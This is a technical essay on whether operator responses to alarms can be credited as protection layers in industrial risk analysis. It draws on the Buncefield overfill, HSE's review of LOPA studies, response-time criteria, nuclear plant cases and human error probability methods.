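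The separate switch failed for an unrelated mechanical reason. It had a check lever that staff raised to simulate a full tank and test the alarm circuit. After the test, the lever had to return to the horizontal position, where a padlock was meant to hold it. If it dropped lower, the switch could no longer detect a high level. The lower position existed only because the same model could also detect low levels, a function that Tank 912 did not need. The contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, had installed the switch without the padlock, apparently because its staff thought it was only meant to prevent tampering, so a successful test could leave the switch disabled. In its *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, HSE warned other depots to return the lever to the correct position and lock it after every test.

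The gauge and the switch had separate sensors and would have passed a simple check for shared components, but they were linked by the way the site managed them. Motherwell maintained the gauge and had supplied and installed the switch, and the site's fault records were poor. The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, and nobody had established why. That is a rate of about 50 a year, more than 500 times the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets a company assume for an ordinary control system. Not every sticking threatened an overfill, but the gap illustrates how much a site's own experience can differ from a generic rate. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the unreliable gauge and the frequently disabled switch each increased dependence on the other.

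A supervisor who had noticed the rising level would still have had trouble stopping the flow, because the emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected. The remaining options for that pipeline were a telephone call to another terminal, a manual call point on the neighbouring site, or the high-level switch.

The Competent Authority concluded that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and that protection systems should not rely on operators responding to alarms. UKOPA (2008), a draft paper from Britain's pipeline operators' association, repeats the related recommendation for an automatic overfill system "physically and electrically separate" from the tank gauge. The accident is strong evidence for that separation but weaker evidence about how reliably people respond to alarms, because none sounded that night. The depot's ordinary practice is better evidence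 on that point, since supervisors had sometimes let levels pass the high alarm, and occasionally the high-high alarm, when storage space was short.

### Overfill studies after Buncefield

After the explosion, British fuel sites used LOPA to decide how much overfill protection they needed and sent their studies to HSE. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), of HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory, assessed how well the sites had done this in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (HSE research report RR716). HSE supplied 15 studies, and the reviewers examined seven in detail, chosen to cover different sites and methods of delivery. They took the companies' information at face value and knew nothing else about the sites, so the findings concern the reasoning on paper. Across the studies, they found inconsistent treatment of dependence between initiating events and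 protection layers, and human factors appeared to dominate a number of the error estimates in every study.

Company B, which unloaded petrol from rail cars and a pipeline, labelled its high-level alarm independent, but the alarm appeared to run through the same programmable controller as the gauge alarms. The company also claimed a PFD of 0.079 for the gauge alarms and the supervisor's response, which is below the minimum of 0.1 allowed for equipment not built to the standard. Chambers and colleagues would not have credited either alarm layer when gauge failure was the initiating event without a calculation of common-cause failures.

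Company A, which received ethanol and kerosene by ship, claimed one layer for an operator watching the level gauges and another for a different operator responding to a separate alarm. Each layer had a PFD of 0.19, combining 0.1 for the equipment with 0.1 for the person. The reviewers considered both credits generally reasonable if the layers were independent. But if the two operators were highly dependent, the joint failure probability would be about 0.073 instead of 0.036, even with independent equipment.

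The same company may have counted one operator twice. To estimate how often a ship would arrive with too much ethanol and start an overfill, it multiplied 14 deliveries a year by 0.001 each for errors in the ship's documents and the cargo check, and by 0.1 for the tank operator who monitors the transfer. The result is an initiating frequency of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or once in about 700,000 years, before any credit for protection layers. The company then credited an operator again, for monitoring the level, as the first protection layer.

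Company D went further. Its calculation for excess fuel on a ship included separate factors for a tank operator monitoring the transfer and a tank-side operator watching the gauge, although both apparently relied on the same gauging system. Its entries multiply to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or once in 300 million years, again before any protection layer is counted. Chambers and colleagues found that several of these error probabilities came from an annex to Part 3 of the standard, with no site-specific justification. Multiplying many small probabilities can bring the estimated risk close to zero if nobody checks whether the same person or instrument appears in several of them.

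Company C's study comes closest to the argument about a clear alarm. The staff who set up transfers from rail cars also monitored them, so the company gave the monitoring no credit. It then credited the same staff with a PFD of 0.1 for responding to alarms, arguing that an alarm gives a second chance to catch an error. The reviewers found no justification for the figure. Two of the three initiating events were human errors, namely connecting the wrong tank and misjudging the space left in it. The third was a failure of the gauging system and its software, which could also silence the alarms.

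The reviewers found that only one of the studies included a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when an input changes, and that analysis varied only one input. Company C's study had no sensitivity analysis, and its result was 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. This was below the target of 10⁻⁵, so no further protection was required under the calculation. If the alarm credit applied to every scenario, replacing its value of 0.1 with the high-dependence value of 0.55 would raise the result to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, two and a half times the target.

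## The time available and the time an operator needs

An alarm can be independent of the initiating cause and the other protection layers and still fail as a barrier because the operator acts too late. An analyst therefore compares how long the process allows for a response with how long the operator takes.

Process safety time is defined in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, following IEC 61508, as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, assuming that the safety function does nothing. Maximum allowable response time starts later and usually ends earlier. Bridges and colleagues measure it from when the reading reaches the alarm limit to the point of no return, after which corrective action cannot prevent the accident. They calculate it from the behaviour of the process alone, regardless of how quickly the operator is expected to respond. Within that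 time the operator must diagnose the problem, make the necessary changes and get to safety.

### The order of the limits

Suppose a heated vessel loses its cooling and the pressure starts to climb. The figures are invented.

| Minutes after the failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cooling fails |
| 10 | Pressure reaches the alarm limit |
| 25 | Pressure reaches the trip limit |
| 32 | Point of no return for the operator |
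| 40 | Pressure reaches the design limit and the vessel may rupture |

The process safety time is 40 minutes. The maximum allowable response time is 22 minutes, from minute 10 to minute 32. The last 8 minutes allow for the delay in the process, because the contents stay hot after the operator shuts off the heat and the pressure keeps rising before it falls. If the operator shuts off the heat at minute 35, the action is correct but too late, and the vessel still reaches its design limit.

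The refining magazine PTQ (2025) puts the alarm, the trip and the design limit in the same order. It divides process safety time into the time to reach the trip limit (here 25 minutes) and the time left for the trip to work (15 minutes).

The trip limit also sets an earlier deadline. To keep the pressure below that limit, the operator must act by minute 17, which is 7 minutes after the alarm. This deadline applies if the company credits the alarm with reducing the demand rate on the SIS. The operator has 22 minutes if the company instead credits the alarm as a barrier against rupture that still works when the trip has failed.

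Some authors use "process safety time" for other intervals. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) counts from the initiating event, in line with the IEC. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the IEC definition but then calculate the time from the alarm set point:

process safety time = (value at the hazardous event − alarm set point) / rate of change

That gives 30 minutes for the vessel. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, The Petro Solutions' summary of a book by Peter Clarke, measures the time from the alarm to the last moment for action, which gives 22 minutes. The difference matters whenever a company's rules set a minimum time. If the alarm limit were moved to minute 30, the vessel would still have a process safety time of 40 minutes under the IEC definition, but the operator would have two minutes to act.

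### The parts of the response

Akintoye and Harrow describe the operator's task as detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. Bridges and colleagues combine the middle two and require that

detection + decision + action ≤ maximum allowable response time

Detection starts when the process crosses the limit, which may be before the horn sounds. PTQ gives 5 to 40 seconds as the typical delay from a thermowell, the metal sleeve that protects a temperature probe. That delay is negligible in a 20-minute response but significant in a two-minute one. If the site relies on laboratory samples, detection takes at least one sampling interval plus the time to carry the sample, analyse it and report the result.

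Decision time is the hardest part to estimate. Bridges and colleagues found that people's estimates of it varied, so they use fixed values of 5 minutes for an unmistakable signal in a simple process and 10 minutes for one in a complex unit where the operator has to deduce the cause. Both values assume that somebody is always near the alarm display and has a decision aid such as a troubleshooting guide. If the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault, they do not allow the response to be credited in LOPA.

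These values are deliberately long. For alarms that a site would allow in LOPA, the same paper gives a usual decision time of under a minute. The 10-minute figure comes from nuclear control-room estimates of how the chance of a correct diagnosis grows with time. In drills at three companies, operators took 7 minutes or less on average to decide and act. The fixed value also covers the occasions when the operator hesitates or doubts the reading, so an analyst who replaces it with a shorter one needs evidence from the particular alarm.

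Action covers walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action has worked. Bridges and colleagues propose having at least two senior operators and a process engineer estimate how long this takes, assuming a correct diagnosis. Another approach is to add up the times for basic motions such as walking and reaching. *Modeling operators' emergency response time for chemical processing operations* (2014) adjusts such times for emergencies and estimates that the response is about one-third faster than normal, based on videos of people working at maximum pace, including racing pit crews changing tyres. Pit crews have rehearsed a known task and don't need to work out what is wrong, so the adjustment should apply at most to the physical part of the response.

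The equipment then needs time to respond. PTQ gives typical closing times for shutdown valves of half a second to two seconds per inch of valve size, so a 24-inch valve may take up to 48 seconds to close. Motors and heavy rotating equipment may take minutes to run down. Bridges and colleagues include the valve's travel time, after the operator has started it moving, in the maximum allowable response time. The analyst has to count this time once, either by subtracting it from the time available or by adding it to the time needed. The process's delay after the valve has closed is separate and falls between the point of no return and the accident.

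### A tank that fills in 24 minutes

An invented storage tank has 160 cubic metres of space above its alarm limit, and liquid enters at 400 cubic metres an hour. If nobody acts, it overflows 160 / 400 = 0.4 hours after the alarm limit, or 24 minutes. The level stops rising when the flow stops, so there is no further process delay and the whole 24 minutes is available. The response takes:

- 1 minute to detect the alarm
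- 10 minutes to decide what to do
- 8 minutes to walk to the inlet valve and operate it
- 2 minutes for the valve to travel

The total is 21 minutes, which leaves a margin of 3 minutes. That margin disappears if the fill rate rises by 14%, to about 457 cubic metres an hour, or if the operator needs 3 minutes to get clear of the tank after operating the valve.

Bridges and colleagues usually want a larger margin, with the maximum allowable response time at half the process safety time or less. The rule makes better sense if the site allows the operator at most half the time between the alarm and the accident and keeps the rest in reserve. Taken literally, it is odd, because a site could meet it by setting the alarm later and giving the operator less time. For the tank, the limit is 12 minutes, so a 21-minute response fails. To pass, the site needs 42 minutes between the alarm and the accident,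 so at 400 cubic metres an hour the alarm must sound with 280 cubic metres left.

The half has to be calculated from the time after the alarm. Suppose somebody caused the overfill by entering a wrong delivery volume an hour before the level reached the alarm limit. Under the IEC definition, the process safety time would be 84 minutes and half of it 42, so the original alarm would pass even though the operator would have no more time to respond.

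The multipliers that Bridges and colleagues adapt from a nuclear method for estimating human error give some support for a margin of two. If the operator has more than twice the expected time, and more than 20 minutes, the estimated error falls to between a half and a tenth of its normal value. With only about two-thirds of the expected time, it rises tenfold. The tank's original 24 minutes is 1.14 times the expected 21, too little for a reduction.

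Moving the alarm is only one way to fix the tank.

| Arrangement | Response needed (min) | Alarm to overflow (min) | Half of that (min) | Within half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 21 | 24 | 12 | No |
| Decision time of 5 minutes | 16 | 24 | 12 | No |
| Operator starts the valve from the control room in 1 minute | 14 | 24 | 12 | No |
| Both of these changes | 9 | 24 | 12 | Yes |
| Alarm with 280 m³ left | 21 | 42 | 21 | Yes, exactly |
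| Filling at 200 m³ an hour | 21 | 48 | 24 | Yes |

A shorter decision time is defensible here if the site has a clear guide for the alarm, because a rising tank level needs little diagnosis. Starting the valve from the control room also keeps the operator away from a tank that may be about to overflow, but the site then has to check what that command shares with the other layers. Slower filling works only if the lower rate holds in the accident being analysed. If the overfill starts because somebody forgot to reduce the flow, the operator doesn't get the extra 24 minutes. Working at emergency pace would save less than three minutes of the walk, which would not bring the original design within 12 minutes.

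### The published minimums

Many companies also set a minimum time and give an alarm no credit, or ask for more evidence, if the time available is shorter. Bridges and colleagues want more than 5 minutes for a response made entirely from the control room and more than 10 minutes for one in the field. They cite the CCPS books of 2001 and 2015 for the general criteria on human responses, but their source for these two figures is their own firm's database, which they list as pending, so outsiders cannot yet check the basis for either figure.

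An alarm can meet their minimum times and still not give the operator enough time to respond. A control-room alarm that allows 6 minutes meets the 5-minute minimum, but in a simple process the fixed decision time leaves one minute for both detection and action. In a complex unit, the decision alone takes more than 6 minutes. When less than 15 minutes is available, they no longer accept a PFD of 0.1 based on expert judgement. The site must support it with a calculation or its own data, preferably from drills.

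The exida paper has a longer minimum. Its table, taken from a 2002 book on selecting safety integrity levels, assigns a PFD of 0.1 only if a trained operator who is always monitoring the process has more than 20 minutes to perform the shutdown. Otherwise the PFD is 1, meaning no credit. A response that needs 3 minutes and has 18 available would get no credit, even though it has six times the time it needs. The paper also mentions a company that gives no credit when the process safety time is under 10 minutes. Because exida counts that time from the initiating event, the company's rule could allow credit for an alarm that leaves the operator much less than 10 minutes.

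Akintoye and Harrow use 20 to 30 minutes, a figure from the 2007 edition of EEMUA's guide to alarm systems, Publication 191. EEMUA (2024) has since issued a fourth edition, so a company should check the figure there before adopting it. The guide contains no mandatory requirements, according to a presentation from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021). The Petro Solutions gives 10 to 15 minutes as the typical company minimum for action from the control room and leaves field responses to case-by-case assessment.

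For fuel tanks, the reference is API 2350, the American Petroleum Institute's *Overfill Prevention for Storage Tanks in Petroleum Facilities* (2020), which the institute reconfirmed in November 2025. PROCESS Worldwide's *Reducing the Risk of Overfills* explains that the standard's response time covers detecting the level, raising the alarm and stopping the fill. According to the trade site Inspenet, the owner must establish this time for each tank. If nobody has calculated it, default minimums apply: 60 minutes for category 0, 45 for category 1, 30 for category 2 and 15 for category 3. *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms*, from the level-sensor maker APG, gives the same figures for categories 2 and 3.

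These categories depend on the measuring and alarm equipment and are not a scale from attended to unattended sites. E2G's *Aboveground Storage Tank Overfill Prevention* describes category 0 as tanks that staff gauge by hand. The instrument maker Emerson describes category 3 tanks as having an alarm independent of the automatic gauge, and these tanks may be attended, semi-attended or unattended. The shortest default time can therefore apply at a site where the nearest person is some distance away.

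If the invented tank's alarm were set using the category 3 default of 15 minutes, it could sound with 100 cubic metres of space left. The operator needs 21 minutes to respond, so the tank could overflow for up to 6 minutes and spill as much as 40 cubic metres. A site that knows its response takes 21 minutes has to use that figure, whatever the default.

| Source | Minimum | Interval that it applies to | If the time is shorter |
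|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and colleagues | Over 5 min (control room), over 10 min (field) | Alarm limit to point of no return | Response does not meet their criteria |
| Bridges and colleagues | 15 min | Time to detect, diagnose and act | Calculation or site data needed |
| exida | Over 20 min | Time to perform the shutdown | No credit |
| Company described by exida | 10 min | Initiating event to hazardous event | No credit |
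| Akintoye and Harrow, citing EEMUA | 20–30 min | Compared with the time from alarm set point to design limit | Not effective as an IPL |
| The Petro Solutions | 10–15 min (control room) | Alarm to last moment for action | Alarm is not a valid IPL |
| Inspenet, on API 2350 | 60, 45, 30 or 15 min | Detecting the level to stopping the fill | Shorter time needs a calculation for the tank |

### Nuclear plants and the 11.3-minute switchover

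American nuclear plants have had a standard for operator response times, ANSI/ANS-58.8, since at least 1984. The American Nuclear Society's 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set time requirements that a plant had to meet before its safety analysis could credit an operator's action. The requirements consisted of one calculated interval for diagnosis and another for the operator's actions, with an exception for the use of performance data. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time requirements of each action.

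According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the standard's 1984 edition estimated reasonable response times, but plants could use other intervals if their analysis considered human performance. The standard also allowed an operator to perform a safety action only if one wrong manipulation would not push the plant beyond its design requirements.

A 1996 change to the emergency procedures at Salem Unit 2 assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the source of emergency cooling water after a small leak. The switchover the NRC had approved earlier already involved more than ten manual actions, starting from a low-level alarm on the water tank. The NRC found that the plant had not justified the shorter time for the most demanding case, in which one of the valves failed to close automatically. The training simulator could not reproduce that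 failure, and the crew trials left out the extra steps it would require. The analysis also omitted credible operator errors that would have lengthened the response.

An assumption about the plant can also lengthen the estimated time available. At Prairie Island, the emergency water intake could not deliver its design flow when the river was low, so the licensee planned to have operators isolate some of the cooling loads after an earthquake. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would stay usable for at least an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action because nobody had evaluated that use of the canal, and because errors in the new operator actions could have caused accidents that the safety analysis had not covered.

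In 1978, the NRC also began considering a general time criterion for deciding which actions to automate. A 1996 NRC draft guide endorsed the 1994 standard. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, staff closed the question in 2000 without new requirements because they judged that better training, simulators, emergency procedures and plant-specific risk studies had dealt with the concern.

### Fixed minimums or a calculation for each scenario

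A calculation is a better guide to whether a response will succeed than a rule of 10 or 20 minutes, because the time needed depends on where the valve is and how fast the process moves, which the rule leaves out. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's regulator, HSE, gives the principle that alarm levels should leave operators enough time for their defined response before conditions escalate. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a paper presented through the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, likewise calls for sites to define both the action and the time it takes.

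The argument for fixed minimums is that decision time is largely a judgement, so a team that wants the credit can make almost any alarm pass by estimating 2 minutes instead of 10. Salem's engineers had both a calculation and crew trials, and still missed the hardest case. A fixed minimum is crude, but a team can't reduce it to get the credit.

The two approaches work best in sequence, with a minimum to quickly reject alarms that leave almost no time and a calculation with a margin to decide the rest. Bridges and colleagues do roughly this, although their minimum of 5 minutes is too low to reject much. The 20 minutes in the exida paper is more useful as a screening value for sites without their own estimate than as a ban on every faster response. An alarm that meets either minimum should still not be credited if the calculated response, including the margin, does not fit within the time available.

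### The price of an earlier alarm

Lowering the alarm limit gives operators more time to respond, but it can also make the alarm sound during normal operation. Suppose staff at the invented tank normally stop each delivery with 200 cubic metres of space left. An alarm set to sound with 160 cubic metres left does so only when they have missed the stop, while one set at 280 sounds on every delivery, 12 minutes before the normal stop. With 100 deliveries a year and one missed stop in ten years, about one alarm in a thousand would need any action beyond the planned stop. Such a signal barely meets the IEC definition of an alarm, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

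The site can avoid this by ending normal deliveries earlier, for example with 300 cubic metres left, but it then loses 100 cubic metres of usable space. Emerson makes the same point about tank owners who must accept very conservative levels because they have not determined a response time. APG advises owners who want more capacity to document a shorter response time or buy better level measurement. Since a shorter estimate is worth money to the company, someone with no stake in the tank's capacity should check it.

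In some processes, an earlier alarm gives the operator very little extra time. Akintoye and Harrow studied a distillation column at a para-xylene plant, testing high temperature at a compressor, high pressure in the column and low level in its base. They estimated the time from the set point to the limit with their formula, then checked it in a dynamic simulation. In all three cases the time was well below 20 minutes, and they concluded that an alarm would not be effective as an IPL.

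Their set points show how much more time an earlier alarm could give. Normal column pressure was 0.6 bar above atmospheric, the set point was 0.9 and the design limit was 5.3. If the pressure rises at a constant rate, lowering the set point to normal pressure adds only 7% to the time, and the alarm would then sound continually. The same change would add 45% for the compressor temperature and 87% for the liquid level, again with a continual alarm. For the column pressure, at least, an earlier alarm could not give the operator enough time, so the designers would have to rely on an automatic trip or change the process.

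## The failure probability of 0.1

An alarm that is independent of the cause and sounds early enough still needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the calculation, usually 0.1. The constant presence of an operator, the reason given by the team in the polymerisation example, does not explain why the response would fail one time in ten rather than one in three or one in fifty.

### The standard values

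The draft annex that Frederickson reproduced lists three typical failure probabilities for people. The consultancy exida uses three categories, and Bridges and colleagues accept one value under stated conditions.

| Source | Kind of response | PFD | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft annex | Operator response to alarms | 0.1 | None stated |
| Draft annex | Human performance, trained | 0.01 | No stress |
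| Draft annex | Human performance | 0.5 to 1.0 | Under stress |
| exida | Normal response | 0.1 | Ample indications, training, more than 20 minutes, constant monitoring |
| exida | Drilled response | 0.01 | All of those, plus written procedures that staff follow strictly and drill until the response is automatic |
| exida | Unreliable response | 1.0 | Conditions for a normal response not met |
| Bridges and colleagues | Response to a critical alarm | 0.1 | At least 15 minutes, explicit criteria and instructions, one responder, feedback that the action is working |

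If any of the conditions in the last row is not met, Bridges and colleagues require a calculation or site data before they accept 0.1. They note that the two CCPS books on LOPA also allow a human response to count as a layer.

The draft annex does not explain how its three values fit together. An operator facing a runaway reaction may be both trained and under stress, so an analyst could justify anything from 0.01 to 1.0 by choosing a different row. One way to reconcile them is to treat 0.1 as an average over calm and stressful occasions. If a share s of the demands come when the operator is under stress, the average is

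0.01 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s

This equals 0.1 when s is 0.18, or when s is 0.09 if the harsher value of 1.0 is used for stress. On the annex's figures, 0.1 therefore suits a plant where stress affects roughly one demand in ten or one in five. If stress affects half of demands, the average PFD is between 0.26 and 0.51, a risk reduction factor of only 2 to 4. The higher share is plausible because, as exida points out, safety-critical alarms are most likely to sound during major upsets.

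exida did not use its own normal value in the worked example in the same paper. The example starts with a loss of cooling water once every two years and gives the operator a PFD of 0.2. The result is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ fires a year, twice what 0.1 would have given. The paper defends 0.2 against the objection that it is too cautious, and adds that even an 80% success rate might be generous once fatigue, poor training and alarm overload come into play.

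exida's table also pairs a PFD of 0.1 with SIL 1 and 0.01 with SIL 2. Under the IEC bands, exactly 0.1 falls just outside SIL 1, and exactly 0.01 is still SIL 1. A reader who takes the labels literally could claim one level too many.

### Where the number came from

The draft annex cites no source for its 0.1. The most likely published source is the estimates for nuclear control rooms in Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which also supplied the formulas for dependence between tasks. According to a summary by Bridges and colleagues, a worker with at least 10 minutes has a 90% chance of diagnosing the problem correctly, and one with 40 minutes has a 99% chance. An analyst who wants to rely on the 99% should take it from the handbook's table, not from a one-sentence summary.

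Even if the summary is exact, the 90% figure is a poor match for the PFD of an alarm function. It covers only diagnosis, but an alarm function also needs the operator to carry out the action and the sensor and valve to work. The figure describes nuclear operators, whose employers must test them every year on abnormal procedures. It also depends on the time available, whereas analysts often enter 0.1 without reference to time.

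Experience in the process industries gives some separate support for 0.1. Bridges and colleagues put the lower limit of observed error at about one in ten "or a little better" for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm. They expect a company to approach that limit only with excellent control of training, procedures, fatigue and the other influences on performance. On that account, a very good site achieves 0.1, so the figure is not a cautious default for an average site.

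Better numbers are scarce. *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012), from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, describes how reliability engineers in the 1960s treated people like any other component and tried to build databases of human error. The effort faded, mainly because people make choices and react to their surroundings in ways that components do not. Companies may also have been unwilling to publish data on poor performance. Later methods took a base probability from whatever source was available and used expert judgement to adjust it for conditions such as time pressure and training.

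In the guidance's example, those conditions could raise the failure probability of a simple task a thousandfold, from 0.0001 in an ideal laboratory to 0.1 under stress or distraction. It is often hard to tell whether a base figure came from a laboratory, a simulator, a working plant or somebody's opinion. A review for HSE found 72 methods of human reliability analysis, 17 of them potentially useful to the regulator. According to the Energy Institute, nobody has conclusively validated any of the methods.

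The guidance therefore warns against copying values from tables without considering local conditions. The overfill studies after Buncefield had done this with several of their human error figures. It also warns that, over the years, people come to treat an estimate as a true measure of the operating risk and forget its caveats.

### What the equipment leaves for the operator

The invented alarm loop used earlier, with failure probabilities of 2% for the sensor, 1% for the display, 5% for the operator and 3% for the valve, just missed a PFD of 0.1. Turning the calculation round gives the largest human error probability that the loop can tolerate. The three pieces of equipment all work with probability

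0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.941

and the function reaches a PFD of 0.1 only if

human error probability ≤ 1 − 0.9 / 0.941 = 0.044

The equipment accounts for more than half of the allowed failure probability, so the operator has to respond correctly about 96 times in 100. If the operator has only the handbook's 90% chance of diagnosing the problem correctly, and then makes a mistake in carrying out the action one time in 100, the function's PFD is 0.16 and its risk reduction factor is about 6.

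Stauffer and Clarke's *Using alarms as a layer of protection* (2015) likewise includes the reliability of the alarm hardware in the evaluation, along with response time, training and human factors. Company A's PFD of 0.19 in the HSE overfill review also covered both equipment and operator, and is close to the 0.2 in exida's example. A team that uses 0.1 for the whole layer is claiming a lower failure probability than Company A did, and needs to show that its equipment or its operator is more reliable.

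### Calculating the human part

Bridges and colleagues offer a way to estimate the operator's share from conditions at the site. They adapted it from SPAR-H, a simplified method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005 for nuclear plants. Their version starts with a human error probability of 0.0008, the lowest baseline they consider possible. (The paper gives this as a rate "per year", but the later steps only make sense if it is the probability of failing one response.) A practice factor then raises it:

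practice factor = (250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)²

Here n is the number of times a year the operator practises the response, in drills or real alarms. At 250 practices a year, roughly one every working day, the factor is close to 1. At one practice a year it is 27.5, which gives an error probability of 0.022. The second term has little effect below several hundred practices a year. Above that it raises the error probability again, perhaps to represent boredom, though the paper does not explain it.

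The analyst also chooses a multiplier for each of ten human factors, including stress, procedures, fatigue and the quality of the displays. The paper lists the steps but never prints the formula that joins them. The natural reading is to multiply everything:

human error probability = 0.0008 × practice factor × multiplier₁ × … × multiplier₁₀

The response gets no credit if the result is above 0.1, and if the result is lower, it still gets only the standard value of 0.1.

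The next table applies this reading to an operator who practises once a year. The last two columns add the invented equipment from above.

| Conditions | Combined multiplier | Human error probability | PFD of the whole function | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors nominal | 1 | 0.022 | 0.080 | 12.6 |
| High stress | 2 | 0.044 | 0.100 | Just under 10 |
| High stress and slight fatigue | 4 | 0.088 | 0.142 | 7.1 |
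| Incomplete procedure alone | 8 | 0.176 | 0.224 | 4.5 |

Whether the row with stress and fatigue passes depends on what the calculation includes. It passes under the method as written, which compares only the human error probability of 0.088 with the limit of 0.1. It would fail if the method used the PFD of the whole function, which is 0.142. Elsewhere in the paper, Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to consider the reliability of the alarm and of the equipment the operator uses, but the final step leaves both out, and a team following the steps in order could easily miss them.

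Analysts should normally assume high stress when they credit an alarm. Bridges and colleagues expect stress in a real response to be high but not extreme, and they double the error rates from drills to allow for it. Their table defines "slight fatigue" as working more than 8 hours a day and up to 48 hours a week. A 12-hour day counts as moderately degraded fitness, which multiplies the error probability by 5. For an operator who practises once a year, a 12-hour day combined with high stress would raise the human error probability to 0.22, too high for the response to get any credit.

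More practice can make up for some of this. With every factor nominal, the human error probability stays at or below 0.1 if the operator practises at least once every 12.5 years. That is hard to believe and suggests that the formula is too lenient for responses that operators almost never practise. With high stress and slight fatigue, the longest permissible interval between practices is about 15 months. An operator with an incomplete procedure would need to practise two or three times a year, although completing the procedure would be simpler. Extra time also helps. When the invented tank filled at the slower rate, the operator had 48 minutes for a 21-minute response, which is enough under the method to at least halve the estimate.

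Some of the multipliers are marked as normal for the process industry, including 2 for slight fatigue and 20 for procedures that are missing from the field or at most 75% accurate. Together, these two raise the failure probability from 0.022 to 0.88 for an operator who practises once a year, before any allowance for stress. If these values are in fact normal, the typical plant should get no credit for operator response. Yet Bridges and colleagues report in the same paper that every operator responded correctly and in time in drills at three companies. Those companies may have been much better than typical, or the multipliers may be too high.

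### A comparison with the original method

The original SPAR-H worksheets, reproduced in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, assign a nominal error probability of 0.01 to diagnosis and 0.001 to action. The analyst applies multipliers to each and adds the results, so the total under nominal conditions is 0.011. The version for process plants gives 0.022 with one practice a year and matches the nuclear figure with about three.

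The multiplier for an incomplete procedure is 20 in the original nuclear method and 8 in the adaptation. The starting values also differ, so the resulting failure probabilities are close, at 0.22 and 0.176 respectively, and both are well above 0.1. This agreement is reassuring about the importance of the procedure, but it is weak evidence for the numbers because one method is derived from the other.

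Multiplying can also produce impossible results. An incomplete procedure (20), a poor display (10) and high stress (2) have a product of 400, which would turn the nominal diagnosis error of 0.01 into a probability of 4. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors:

corrected probability = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

where N is the nominal probability and M the product of the multipliers. In this case it gives 0.80. The adaptation does not include the correction. For its pass-or-fail purpose this makes little difference, because a response that bad would fail either way.

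The Energy Institute raises the opposite concern. Most methods assume that the influences act separately, but an operator who is both inexperienced and short of time may do worse than multiplying the two effects would suggest. A correction that keeps the probability below 1 does not address this. Some influences also change from hour to hour. A site may always have a good procedure and a clear display but be short of staff on the night an alarm sounds.

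The multipliers and the practice formula rest on limited public evidence. Bridges and colleagues modified the nuclear list to reflect general industry data and their own firm's internal data, but they show no data for the exponent of 0.6 or the base of 0.0008. They estimate that a specialist needs about 15 minutes to check one response. The method is useful for finding the factor that raises the failure probability most, such as a missing procedure, but it is not precise enough to distinguish an operator failure rate of 8.8% from one of 12%.

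### What practitioners claim

In exida's *New Benchmark Survey* (2012), the consultancy invited people in the industry to describe how they treated alarms as safeguards. The survey closed in October 2012, and over 200 safety practitioners from around the world replied. Stauffer, in *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)*, reported the risk reduction that they typically took for an operator's response:

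| Risk reduction factor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 1 (no credit) | 10% |
| Above 1 and up to 9.9 | About 35% |
| 10 | 43% |

His summary does not include the factor claimed by the remaining 12% or so. Some may claim a factor above 10, since the conference abstract *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) mentions companies that allow up to 100.

A factor of 10 was the most common claim, but fewer than half of the respondents made it. Stauffer suggests that respondents who claimed less than 10 may be using a quantitative form of LOPA. That would fit the calculation for the whole chain, in which ordinary equipment and a fairly good operator tend to give a factor between 5 and 10.

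The respondents chose to answer a consultancy's invitation, so they may be more interested in alarms than the industry at large, and their answers are now fourteen years old. The answers also describe what analysts enter in worksheets, not how often operators respond correctly, so the popularity of 10 is no evidence that it is right.

Another answer raises doubts about how teams choose these alarms. The hazard study that precedes a LOPA should have identified the alarms that matter. Stauffer, in *When is an Independent Protection Layer (IPL) not a Safeguard*, found that only 12.4% of respondents said all the alarms in their LOPAs came from that study, while 51% appeared to find new ones frequently. He reads this as a sign of poor hazard studies. It could also mean that some teams look for an alarm to credit when the calculation comes out a factor of ten too high. An alarm first recorded when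 the team needed its credit deserves closer scrutiny than one identified in the hazard study.

### The case for giving no credit

In Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, Martin Anderson, a former HSE inspector, describes two principles he applied as a regulator: major hazard safety must not depend on a human response to an alarm, and a company can claim only limited risk reduction from alarms. He reasons that an operator has to detect the alarm, diagnose the cause, work out a response and carry it out in time, and may fail at any of these steps even if the hardware is perfect.

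After the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, HSE recommended that ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm. The Buncefield investigators reached a similar conclusion about overfill protection.

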